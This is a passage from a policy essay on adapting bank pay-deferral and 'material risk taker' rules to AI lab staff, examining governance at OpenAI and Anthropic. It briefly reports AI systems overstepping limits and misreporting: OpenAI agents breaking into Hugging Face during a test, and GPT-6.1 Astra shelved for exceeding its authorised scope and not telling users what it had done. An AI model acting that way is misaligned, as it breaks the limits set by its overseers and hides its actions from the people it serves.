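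Earlier evidence had supported longer deferral periods. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a UK inquiry set up after the financial crisis, concluded that regulators should require banks to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years. When the PRA chose seven years for senior managers in 2015, it based the decision partly on the commission's work and partly on the length of the business cycle. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had put the typical business cycle at five to seven years and credit cycles at eight to 30. The PRA did not claim in 2024 that these cycles had become shorter. An outside panel that reviewed its cost-benefit analysis pointed out that the draft left out the 30% of problems found after four years. The PRA then added a discussion of them and said the remaining risk was within its tolerance.

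These figures all concern banks, so they don't show how long an AI lab takes to discover that a training or release decision was a mistake. Nobody appears to have collected comparable data for labs.

### How many people leave the rules, and what banks save

In its consultation, the PRA expected the number of material risk takers to fall but found the size of the fall hard to estimate. At the large firms it studied, 20% of material risk takers were identified by pay alone. That figure is a rough upper limit on the fall at those firms, since banks will judge that some of these people affect risk and keep them classified as material risk takers.

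The second group is still identified as material risk takers, but the wider exemption spares them deferral. Across 21 large firms, the PRA expected the number of exempt material risk takers to rise from about 2,180 (21% of the total) to about 3,070 (29%), an increase of roughly 900 people. The true number may be slightly lower because the calculation did not adjust for staff who were risk takers for only part of the year.

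The PRA estimated that about 180 firms would together save £55 million in compliance costs over ten years, in present value, and spend about £5 million adapting. The net benefit of £50 million is under £30,000 per firm per year, which is small for an industry of this size, although large banks presumably save more than small ones. The regulators did not repeat the calculation for the looser final rules and expected any further change in costs to be negligible.

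### Competitiveness against safety

The regulators' larger argument for the reform was about recruitment, and the compliance savings alone would be a weak reason for it. Banks had told them that the seven-year period made it hard to attract senior people from abroad and from other sectors, including technology. Most other countries the PRA reviewed had shorter periods. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA, said the rules would "cut red tape without encouraging the reckless pay structures" that contributed to the 2008 crisis. The regulators did not quantify the recruitment benefit.

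They also argued that shorter deferral could make banks safer. A 2022 Bank of England working paper by Sakalauskaite and Harris found some evidence that banks responded to longer deferral with higher total pay and a larger fixed share. Banks can't apply malus to a salary, and salaries are harder to cut in a downturn. If shorter deferral leads banks to move pay back into bonuses, more pay will be at risk. This is plausible, but the finding is a correlation, and the benefit depends on banks reversing a shift they have already made.

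The regulators tightened the rules in one important respect by requiring banks to consider cutting the variable pay of people who are responsible for a failure because of their role or seniority. In 80% of the cases where a bank had used malus on some staff, no senior manager had lost any pay. The PRA also expects banks to consider cuts when someone breaches the bank's risk limits, even if no loss follows. Morton worried that the new rule depends on what is "reasonable", a word open to many interpretations. The PRA declined to add detailed guidance because it preferred to leave banks discretion.

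Respondents strongly supported the reform overall, but there were only 20, and banks had an interest in looser rules. One respondent warned against encouraging a culture of risk-taking at odds with a firm's long-term health. The building societies wanted the FCA to keep focusing on the link between pay, conduct and culture after it moved most of its rules into the PRA's rulebook.

The case for changing the identification test seems stronger than the case for cutting deferral to four years. The pay threshold apparently caught many people who were not material risk takers, and banks still have to review their very highest earners. The shorter deferral period gives up a known safeguard against slow failures for recruitment benefits that nobody has measured. An AI rule could copy the new identification test without the shorter deferral period.

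### Changes in 2026

The bank pay rules do not appear to have changed again since October 2025, but the surrounding rules on individual accountability may change. On 22 October 2026 the PRA and FCA proposed abolishing the Certification Regime, under which firms confirm every year that staff in potentially harmful roles are fit and proper. According to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the PRA would still require reasonable steps to ensure that people in those roles have integrity, and would keep three conduct rules for material risk takers and certain others. Wrongly leaving someone off a bank's list of material risk takers would then matter more, because for some employees the list would determine whether those conduct rules still apply to them, as well as how the bank pays them.

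The same proposals would remove the requirement for regulators to approve the chairs of the risk and remuneration committees, who help oversee the list, before they start. Firms would only have to notify the regulators of these appointments, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). The regulators say they would not accept weaker candidates or less careful checks by firms. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and new rules could follow in the second half of that year.

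The FCA is considering going further for investment firms it regulates alone, which do not include banks. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA's 2026 proposals would end mandatory deferral, malus and clawback for these firms. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the FCA's preferred option would have firms design their own deferral policies under board oversight. The alternative would keep mandatory deferral for firms above certain thresholds. The consultation closed in September 2026.

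## A role test applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

A regulator applying the banks' role test to an AI lab would need to know who can approve or stop the most important decisions: starting or continuing a large training run, signing off on safety, and releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frameworks that contain some of this information.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too.

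Before a release, staff send test results and a report on the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

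The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leaders can decide without its participation, and they choose its chair and appoint its members to one-year terms. But the group itself approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and it decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a great deal, because a model outside the framework needs no sign-off under it.

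It is less clear who controls training. The framework deals mainly with releases and does not specify who approves the start of an ordinary training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, provides for approval of "continued development" where the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not name the approver. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the public can. The conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so people lower down presumably settle some of them.

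Stopping a run takes much less authority than approving one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI later built a "Control Room" that can halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an instruction.

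| OpenAI decision | Recommends | Decides | Can stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Advisory group, if the model may be Critical | Chief executive or designee, if the model may be Critical; otherwise unspecified | Safety, security and research teams after an alert; the board |
| Safety sign-off | Advisory group | Chief executive or designee | The board |
| Release | Advisory group | Chief executive or designee | The board |

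The board's committee oversees all three. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, also oversee the most serious risks.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic has rewritten its equivalent document more often. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The procedure described next comes from version 2.2, of May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy comprehensively in February 2026, so the current version may allocate these decisions differently.

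Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff tested a new model and wrote a report on whether it was safely below the company's danger thresholds, with recommendations about release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, received the report and made the final determination. The officer was also responsible for approving training decisions that depended on such assessments.

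A role test would easily identify this officer. The officer also received anonymous staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, so could end up handling a complaint about a decision he or she had approved. A bank would normally separate those jobs. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026, which may have reduced the problem.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, provides part of the company's outside oversight. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust has been able since April to request external reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them before they can serve. These powers apply to the evidence about risk and don't include approving a release.

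Anthropic's rules on pausing development have also changed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The more a lab relies on such discretion, the more it matters who exercises it and what that person stands to gain from continuing development.

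Before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) adequate. Because a committee makes this decision, a bank-style test would cover each voting member. At OpenAI, by contrast, the same test would cover the chief executive, but it would not cover people simply for belonging to the advisory group.

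### Who decided on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to make all three decisions about one family of models. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It paused a larger run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

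On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

If OpenAI followed its published framework, either its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated made the final decision. The 1 September announcement refers throughout to what "we" believe. It does not identify the decision-maker or mention the advisory group's recommendation or any board review.

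The restart of the large training run is even harder to trace. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it was still rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and no new version appears to be public. OpenAI restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A pay rule should probably cover whoever wrote those requirements and whoever judged that the run met them.

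On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. The article does not name the person who decided against the release, so Jain may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it.

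These gaps matter less for identifying risk takers than for cutting their pay. Risk takers are identified by the authority they already hold, so Altman, any designee and Jain would all qualify through their positions. If a release went badly wrong and the lab wanted to apply malus, it would need to know who had approved the release and what the advisers had recommended. OpenAI has promised to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so the evidence may exist inside the company, but a regulator would need access to it.

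### Translating the bank criteria

The table matches the bank criteria with roles at a lab. No regulator has proposed these equivalents, and the last column is a judgement about how well each one works.

| Bank criterion | Lab equivalent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Board members and senior management | Board members and executives | Good |
| Approving or vetoing a new product | Approving or vetoing a model's release or its move to internal use | Good |
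| Approving credit worth at least 0.5% of core capital | Committing at least 0.5% of yearly training compute | Poor: compute does not measure possible losses |
| Approving trades above a value-at-risk threshold | None | Labs have no comparable estimate of loss |
| Heading a group whose members' combined authority reaches a threshold | Heading a research group whose members can together commit 0.5% of compute | Poor, for the same reason as the credit row |
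| Managing a category of risk, such as credit risk | Managing a category of risk, such as cyberattacks | Good |
| Heading a control function | Heading an evaluation or safety team | Fair: some teams may not be independent |
| Heading information security | The same role | Unchanged |
| Heading information technology | Heading the infrastructure for training and testing | Good |
| Managing a unit with at least 2% of internal capital | None | Labs do not allocate capital to cover risk |

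Release approval is the easiest criterion to carry over because the bank version has no minimum size. A lab version should also cover the step from research to internal use, because an AI agent with access to a company's own systems can do damage before any customer uses it.

OpenAI's advisory group recommends but does not vote on releases, so a literal translation of the bank rules would leave out any members who don't qualify through another role. Yet the group's advice on a dangerous model may well determine whether it is released. A lab rule should therefore also cover the members of any body whose recommendation the decision-maker normally receives before a release.

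For control functions, a regulator could start from a list OpenAI has already published. The people who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The head of preparedness would clearly count as a risk taker. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework.

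It is less certain that these teams are independent enough to count as control functions. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, on the blocked training runs. There may be good practical reasons for one person to run both research and safety, since safety work often requires changing how a model is trained, but a bank would not usually put the head of lending in charge of checking the loans.

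Bank rules treat the power to veto a decision like the power to approve it, so applying them literally to a lab might cover every engineer who can pause a training run when an alarm goes off. This seems a mistake, because these engineers need to act quickly and a lab shouldn't make their job less attractive. It would be better to cover the people who can authorise a run to resume, because they are the ones who accept the risk.

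### Why compute is a poor substitute for capital

Most importantly, a lab has no equivalent of a bank's capital base. The threshold of 0.5% of a bank's core capital indicates how much damage one bad decision could do, because a bank that lends that much and recovers nothing loses all of it. The same percentage of a lab's yearly compute measures only what the lab spends. A failed training run of that size might waste some money, or it might produce a model that causes a catastrophe.

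Compute is still somewhat useful as a criterion. Labs have to ration it, so someone must approve large allocations, and those approvals should be easy to verify. A lab also knows roughly how much compute a run will need before it starts, when there is no finished model to test. And at least until recently, training with more compute was the main way to make models more capable.

OpenAI's documents show why a threshold based on training compute isn't enough. In its Preparedness Framework, the company said that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". The framework can also apply to small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and to changes that may need no further training by the lab, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or allowing customers to fine-tune it. The July break-in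 at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test. A compute threshold would miss the people who set up that test unless they qualified in another way.

A percentage threshold also rises in absolute terms as a lab's compute grows. Suppose a lab triples its training compute every year. A run that would have used 4.5% of the total in 2024 would use only 0.5% in 2026. A run half that size would fall below the threshold in 2026, even though it would have used 2.25% of the total in 2024 and its model might be just as dangerous as before. A bank's threshold in euros can also rise with its capital, but then the bank has more capital to absorb the loss.

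A lab could instead set the threshold by capability, so that the rule covers anyone who can approve further training, wider access or weaker safeguards for a model the lab has classified as High or Critical. This fits the purpose of a pay rule better. But the lab does the classifying, and a lower classification would shorten the list of people with deferred pay. OpenAI also regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

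A regulator could use both measures: compute to identify the people who approve large runs before anyone knows what the model can do, and capability level to identify the people who make decisions about it afterwards. The regulator could also set a minimum amount of compute that doesn't rise with the size of the lab, although it would have to revise the figure as training became more efficient.

### An invented lab with 5,000 staff

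Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and uses only the simpler compute threshold. It has 12 executives and a release committee of nine, four of whom are executives. Fourteen research leads can commit at least 0.5% of yearly training compute, and three of them are also executives or committee members. The lab also has eight heads of safety, evaluation, security and infrastructure, two of whom are already in the other groups.

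| Group | People | Already counted | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Release committee | 9 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Leads with authority over compute | 14 | 3 | 11 | 28 |
| Heads of safety, evaluation, security and infrastructure | 8 | 2 | 6 | 34 |

The test identifies 34 people, or 0.68% of the staff. Adding up the groups without removing the overlaps would give 43.

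Choices that sound minor can more than double the total. If the lab lowered the compute threshold to 0.1% and this added 46 leads not already counted, the total would rise to 80, or 1.6% of staff. If it kept the original threshold but included 40 engineers who take turns on call and can pause a run, the total would be 74. Even 80 people is a small number for a company this size to manage. It is harder to decide whether the extra people affect risk enough to justify deferring their pay.

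Some of the 34 probably don't belong on the list. The executives might include a head of sales who has never influenced a decision about model safety. Bank rules cover all senior management anyway, partly because that is simple and partly because a senior manager can press colleagues to take risks without a formal role in the decision. A lab's head of sales could do that if a large customer were waiting for a new model.

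The test's omissions are more worrying. It could miss a researcher who designs the rewards that shape a model's behaviour in training, or an engineer who configures the isolated environment where the lab tests the model, because neither sits on a committee or controls much compute.

### Influence without formal authority

The obvious objection to a role test is that it identifies managers, while much of the risk at a lab comes from technical staff. A chief executive who approves a release relies on test results they probably can't check. If an evaluator chose the wrong tests, the executive may approve a dangerous model in good faith.

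Banks have this problem too, for example with analysts whose forecasts guide traders. A rule for labs could copy the UK's general duty to identify risk takers whom the criteria miss, and require each lab to consider who designs rewards, sets up test environments or chooses the evidence for a release decision. But the lab would apply this duty itself, so it would have the same conflict of interest as a bank.

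Safety cases might provide a firmer basis for identifying risk takers. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that treat them as a goal for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If each safety case named the people responsible for its main claims, such as the claim that the test environment cannot reach the internet, a regulator could treat those people as risk takers whatever their rank.

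This could fail if managers persuaded junior staff to sign for judgements the managers had made. A lab might have to show that each signatory had the time, access and authority to refuse. Signatures would also not help when the danger comes from many small engineering choices.

### Rearranging titles and committees

A lab could avoid the rule by turning a nine-member release committee into an advisory panel and giving the formal decision to one executive, who is on the list anyway. In the invented lab, this would take the five committee members who are not executives off the list, unless they also qualified in another way, even though the same people could still meet and reach the same decisions.

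OpenAI's structure shows that a test based on formal votes would be easy to defeat, since a lab might need to change little to do it. OpenAI's leaders already have the final say, appoint the advisers and can name someone else to make a decision. Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed these arrangements to avoid regulation, and no pay rule for lab staff exists.

The rule could instead depend on what people did during the year. It would cover anyone who approved a release, exercised delegated authority or belonged to a body that normally advised on such decisions, even for part of the year. It would treat the stages of a training run as one, so a lab could not split one large approval into several small ones. The lab would also have to explain any change that took people off the list.

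A regulator would have reasonable evidence for checking this. OpenAI's security measures for High models include logging access, recording changes to its systems, and requiring several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Such records can show who authorised something, which a job title may not. Banks have comparable records of trades and credit approvals, but a lab might find it easier to link a decision to the exact model and run.

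Rotation is harder to deal with. If the invented lab replaced its whole nine-person committee every year, 36 people would serve over four years, each with one year's variable pay at risk as a member, instead of the four years' pay that each member of a permanent committee would have at risk. Fresh members may bring better judgement, so a regulator shouldn't ban rotation. It could require the lab to keep deferring some of a member's pay for a year or two after they leave, although this would make people less willing to serve.

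### Deterring safety reviewers

That reluctance could do the most harm among safety staff. A capable researcher might refuse to lead an evaluation team if the job meant waiting four years for part of each bonus, while colleagues who build models could avoid the delay. The rule could then leave the lab with weaker safety reviewers.

Coverage could also distort their decisions. A reviewer who loses deferred pay if an approved model causes harm, but loses nothing by blocking a safe one, has a reason to block too much. Some extra caution may be desirable when the possible harm is catastrophic. But at OpenAI the leaders can overrule or bypass the advisory group, and they are more likely to do so if it objects too often.

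Exempting safety staff is not a very attractive alternative either. A safety head who hides a bad test result to protect a launch can do as much damage as the executive who wants the launch. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final determination, so exempting safety roles might have released one of the company's two most important decision-makers from the rule.

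A better answer is to cover reviewers but limit the reasons for cutting their pay. Reviewers could lose deferred pay for concealing evidence, skipping a required test or signing a statement they knew was false, but not for an honest judgement that later proved wrong. The lab would base their bonuses on the quality of their testing, much as banks do for control staff, and could raise their salaries to compensate for the delay in receiving deferred pay.

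The rule would also cover only a few of them. If the invented lab had 250 people working on evaluation, safeguards, security and incident response, the test would identify the eight heads and any of the other 242 who signed a major part of a safety case. The recruitment problem would remain for the eight heads. Nobody appears to have measured how lab safety staff would respond to deferral, so its size is unknown.

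### California's "covered employee"

California law already defines a category of lab staff by their responsibilities, regardless of pay or job title. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include some serious harms and losses of control.

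A pay rule could not simply borrow this definition, because whistleblower protection has a different purpose. It should reach junior staff, who may see a problem first and be the easiest to punish. In the invented lab, the definition would probably cover most or all of the 250 people in evaluation, safeguards, security and incident response. Those 250 people are 5% of the workforce, about seven times as many as the role test identifies. Many of them can discover a risk but have no power to accept it on the lab's behalf.

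The definition might also leave out people a pay rule needs to cover. A research lead who can launch a very large training run is not obviously responsible for assessing or managing safety incidents, especially if another team has that job. The same could be true of a release-committee member from the product side. Both could argue that they fall outside the definition because other people handle safety.

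Employees would also have different reasons to argue about their status. They would have reason to claim they are covered employees if they report a danger, and to deny they are material risk takers if they expect a large bonus. SB 53 doesn't force a lab to decide in advance whether each employee is covered. The lab can meet its duty to tell covered employees about their rights by displaying a notice at work and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, without listing who is covered. To defer pay, however, it has to decide whose pay to hold back before it awards the bonus.

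## A pay test applied to AI lab staff

The role test identified 34 people at the invented lab, but it could miss researchers who shape a model without formal authority. A pay test might find some of them, because labs pay their most sought-after technical staff very highly. But labs also pay a great deal to people who make no decisions about training, safety or release.

### What labs pay

Much of this pay comes as stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once the employee meets certain conditions.

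The most reliable figures come from company filings. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's UK subsidiary spent £258 million on its staff that year, including £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share awards. It had an average of 110 employees, so the average cost per employee was about £2.3 million. The average salary alone was about £794,000, above the UK's former £660,000 pay threshold for banks. But the subsidiary does sales as well as research, and a few very large packages could distort the average in such a small company.

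Anthropic's listing prospectus put its stock-pay expense at $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Both figures leave out RSUs, because these depended on a listing that the company did not yet consider probable for accounting purposes. The RSUs outstanding in June 2026 would eventually add about $26.6 billion. That is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, or $1.25 million for each year of a four-year award. The estimate is rough because some recipients are not employees.

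The best-known figure for OpenAI's stock pay in 2025, about $6 billion, comes from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* gives that total, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's article, *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History* (Hindustan Times), gives an average of $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, which also comes to $6 billion. According to the same article, stock pay was set to reach 46% of revenue. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, puts revenue for the year at $13 billion, and 46% of that is just under $6 billion.

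The arithmetic works, but the figures are not independent. The Journal relied on data that OpenAI had shown investors in the summer of 2025, so the $6 billion is a projection. No final figure appears to be public. The average also depends on the headcount. If OpenAI averaged 3,000 employees over the year, the same total would be $2 million each.

Meta made the largest reported offers. In 2025, it offered top executives and researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, $1 billion. These offers don't show what anyone received. There seems to be no reliable public figure for a typical research package at any of the four companies, or for average pay at Google DeepMind.

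### How many people the thresholds would catch

Suppose the invented lab pays its 5,000 employees an average of €1.5 million each, including salary and shares. The EU's 0.3% criterion would identify the 15 best-paid. It would identify nobody at a subsidiary the size of OpenAI's in the UK, because such a subsidiary has fewer than 1,000 staff.

The number of staff paid more than €750,000 depends on how the lab distributes the money, which an average cannot show. All three distributions below have the same average.

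| Distribution of pay | €750,000 or more | €1 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns €1.5 million | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 earn €3 million, 1,000 earn €900,000 and 2,000 earn €300,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 earn €100 million and the rest about €505,000 | 50 | 50 |

The middle row seems the most realistic, though only the lab could check. It would make 3,000 people material risk takers, nearly 90 times as many as the role test. They might include most of the technical staff and quite a few others. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that in 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as a major part of total pay.

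The Directive's €500,000 criterion would cover far fewer people, because it also requires an employee to earn at least the average for the board and senior management. Financial Express reports that Anthropic paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $17.96 million in 2025, its president, Daniela Amodei, $16.41 million, and its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, $720,250. If those three were the whole group, a researcher would need to earn $11.7 million to meet the criterion. Falling short of that average wouldn't exempt anyone from the €750,000 criterion, which applies separately.

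### Why exclusions would not fix the result

In the middle row, the lab could apply to exclude any of the 1,000 people on €900,000 who have no material impact on risk. That could already mean a lot of applications. By comparison, 12 large UK firms proposed only 450 exclusions for 2023.

The 2,000 people on €3 million are a harder problem, because the lab would also have to show exceptional circumstances for anyone paid above €1 million. It would struggle to call an engineer's pay exceptional when 40% of its staff earn as much. At least 1,966 of the 2,000 are not among the 34 people identified by role. By comparison, EU banks and the investment firms that follow the same pay rules had a combined total of only 2,266 people earning €1 million or more in 2024.

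A regulator could set a much higher threshold for labs, perhaps €10 million, but would have to keep revising it. Anthropic's stock-pay expense for the first half of 2026 was nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. The UK regulators' objection to fixed thresholds therefore applies even more strongly to labs.

### Counting the value of shares

The EU rule values variable pay on the date of award. Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 RSUs in June 2025, which the prospectus valued at $9.26 million. Under the rule, only that amount counts, and it counts once. The RSUs were worth about $30.3 million at the end of 2025. At the listing price of $83 a share, reported in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), they would be worth $142.5 million.

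This prevents employees whose jobs have not changed from being classed as risk takers because the share price rose. If Anthropic had to count shares at their value when they vest, the listing could have pushed a large part of its workforce over the threshold in a single year.

But valuing shares at award makes pay very uneven from year to year. Rao received 14 million options when he joined in 2024, and no new equity in 2025. Even if each option was worth only 10 cents at the time, the grant was worth $1.4 million, so a pay test based on 2024 would have identified him. A test based on 2025 would not, because his pay of $720,250 was below the €750,000 threshold. Reuters estimated that the options had a gross value of about $1 billion by the time of the listing. A role test would identify him, as head of finance, in both years.

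Valuing shares in a private company also involves judgement. Amodei's 2025 options had an exercise price of $2.38, which would normally reflect the company's valuation of a share at the time. The $9.26 million for his RSUs works out at about $5.39 a share. Companies often revise earlier valuations upwards when they prepare to list, which may explain the gap. A regulator would still have to choose one of the two figures. An award worth €500,000 at the lower price would be worth about €1.13 million at the higher one.

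OpenAI will have this problem for longer. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year, citing safety concerns. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its last completed funding round, and it was reportedly seeking more money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A listing gives shares a market price, but that price fluctuates. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. A pay rule could use the average price over several weeks, so that the day of an award matters less.

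#### Hiring grants

The PRA counts options, hiring bonuses and compensation for pay lost at a previous employer as remuneration. A hiring grant, whether fixed or variable, would therefore count towards a threshold based on total pay. The distinction matters at the next stage, because banks defer only variable pay.

A lab regulator should probably treat hiring grants as variable pay, because otherwise labs could avoid deferral by replacing bonuses with larger grants. A lab could argue that a hiring grant is fixed pay, since the number of shares is known at the start and the employee only has to stay to receive them. The PRA says that variable awards should depend on sustainable performance beyond what the job requires, and an ordinary hiring grant does not, but the PRA still treats guaranteed awards to new recruits as variable pay.

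#### Tender offers

A tender offer lets employees sell shares without waiting for a listing. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company completed a much larger offer, worth about $4.66 billion, in April 2026.

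An employee who sells shares for what they are worth has only exchanged one asset for another, but anything paid above that value can count as pay. The prospectus counted $1.15 million from the 2025 buyback as part of each Amodei's pay, presumably because the price exceeded the official valuation of the shares. The PRA's definition of remuneration includes payments by outsiders in connection with someone's job, so a premium from an investor could count too.

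### Whether vesting already amounts to deferral

Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years, which is also the minimum deferral period for UK banks, but the resemblance is superficial. A banker has already earned a deferred bonus, whereas an employee earns most share awards by continuing to work. A vesting schedule is therefore weak support for any claim by a lab that it already defers pay.

Suppose a lab gives a researcher $4 million of shares on joining, and a quarter vests at the end of each year. Compare this with a $4 million bonus for work already done, all of it deferred on the same schedule and subject to malus and clawback. Two instalments of each award have vested, and the share price has not changed.

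| What happens next | Hiring grant | Deferred bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher resigns | Loses $2 million | Depends on the contract; any unvested part the researcher keeps stays at risk |
| The lab finds that the researcher skipped a required safety test, but does not dismiss them | Loses nothing | Could lose all $4 million |
| The share price halves | The unvested $2 million becomes $1 million | The same |

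Under the grant, a researcher is more likely to lose money by leaving than by being reckless. The lab could dismiss a reckless researcher and so cancel the unvested $2 million, but it may be reluctant to lose someone valuable. It also has no right to recover the vested $2 million unless the contract provides one.

The timing also differs from the bank rule. The last $1 million of the grant pays for the researcher's fourth year of work and vests when that year ends. If the researcher makes a bad decision a month before then, the lab has only that month to discover it. To match that rule, the lab would have to hold back much of the fourth-year pay until the end of the eighth year.

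Labs can also shorten vesting at will. OpenAI used to require new employees to stay 12 months before any shares vested. It cut this to six months and later dropped the requirement. It reportedly wanted employees to take more risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any shares. That may be a good way to encourage ambitious research, but it shows that vesting serves the lab's own recruitment and management needs.

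A lab could make ordinary grants more like deferred pay by adding malus and clawback to its contracts. It could also freeze vesting while it investigates someone whose pay it may cut, as the PRA expects banks to do. These changes seem worthwhile even without a longer waiting period.

The rules would do little about shares that employees already own. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* puts staff holdings at about $44 million per employee on average at the listing price. If a successful model raised the share price by 10%, someone with average holdings would gain $4.4 million. Holding back $600,000 of a new $1 million award is a weak restraint when the possible gain is that large. The holdings would also lose value after a disaster that hurt the company, but the Financial Stability Forum doubted that owning shares restrains most employees.

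### Whether pay tracks decision-making power

Pay and authority go together at the top of Anthropic, where the Amodeis run the company and earn far more than most staff. Below them, the connection is hard to measure because the prospectus does not show how pay varies across the workforce.

The available estimates are of accumulated wealth, and they differ. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold equity worth more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, puts the number at roughly 2,800, including former employees, but it counts only vested equity and assumes a lower company valuation. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that joining early mattered more than being senior, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. An employee hired in 2023 could be much richer than a senior colleague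 hired in 2026.

This is good evidence against using wealth to identify decision-makers, but weaker evidence against a pay test. Valuing shares when they are awarded removes most of the advantage of having joined early. Competition for rare skills still affects pay, but the implications of this are more ambiguous. A researcher for whom a rival would pay $100 million may have no vote on any release, yet probably has unusual influence over how the lab trains its models. That researcher could be a risk taker whom a role test would miss.

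Pay could therefore still prompt a review, as it now does in the UK. The invented lab would decide whether any of its 15 best-paid employees who are not already among the 34 can materially affect its risk. It should spread each hiring grant over the years in which it vests, so that the $4 million grant counts as $1 million a year. Otherwise the list would be mostly recent recruits and would drop people in Rao's position the year after they joined.

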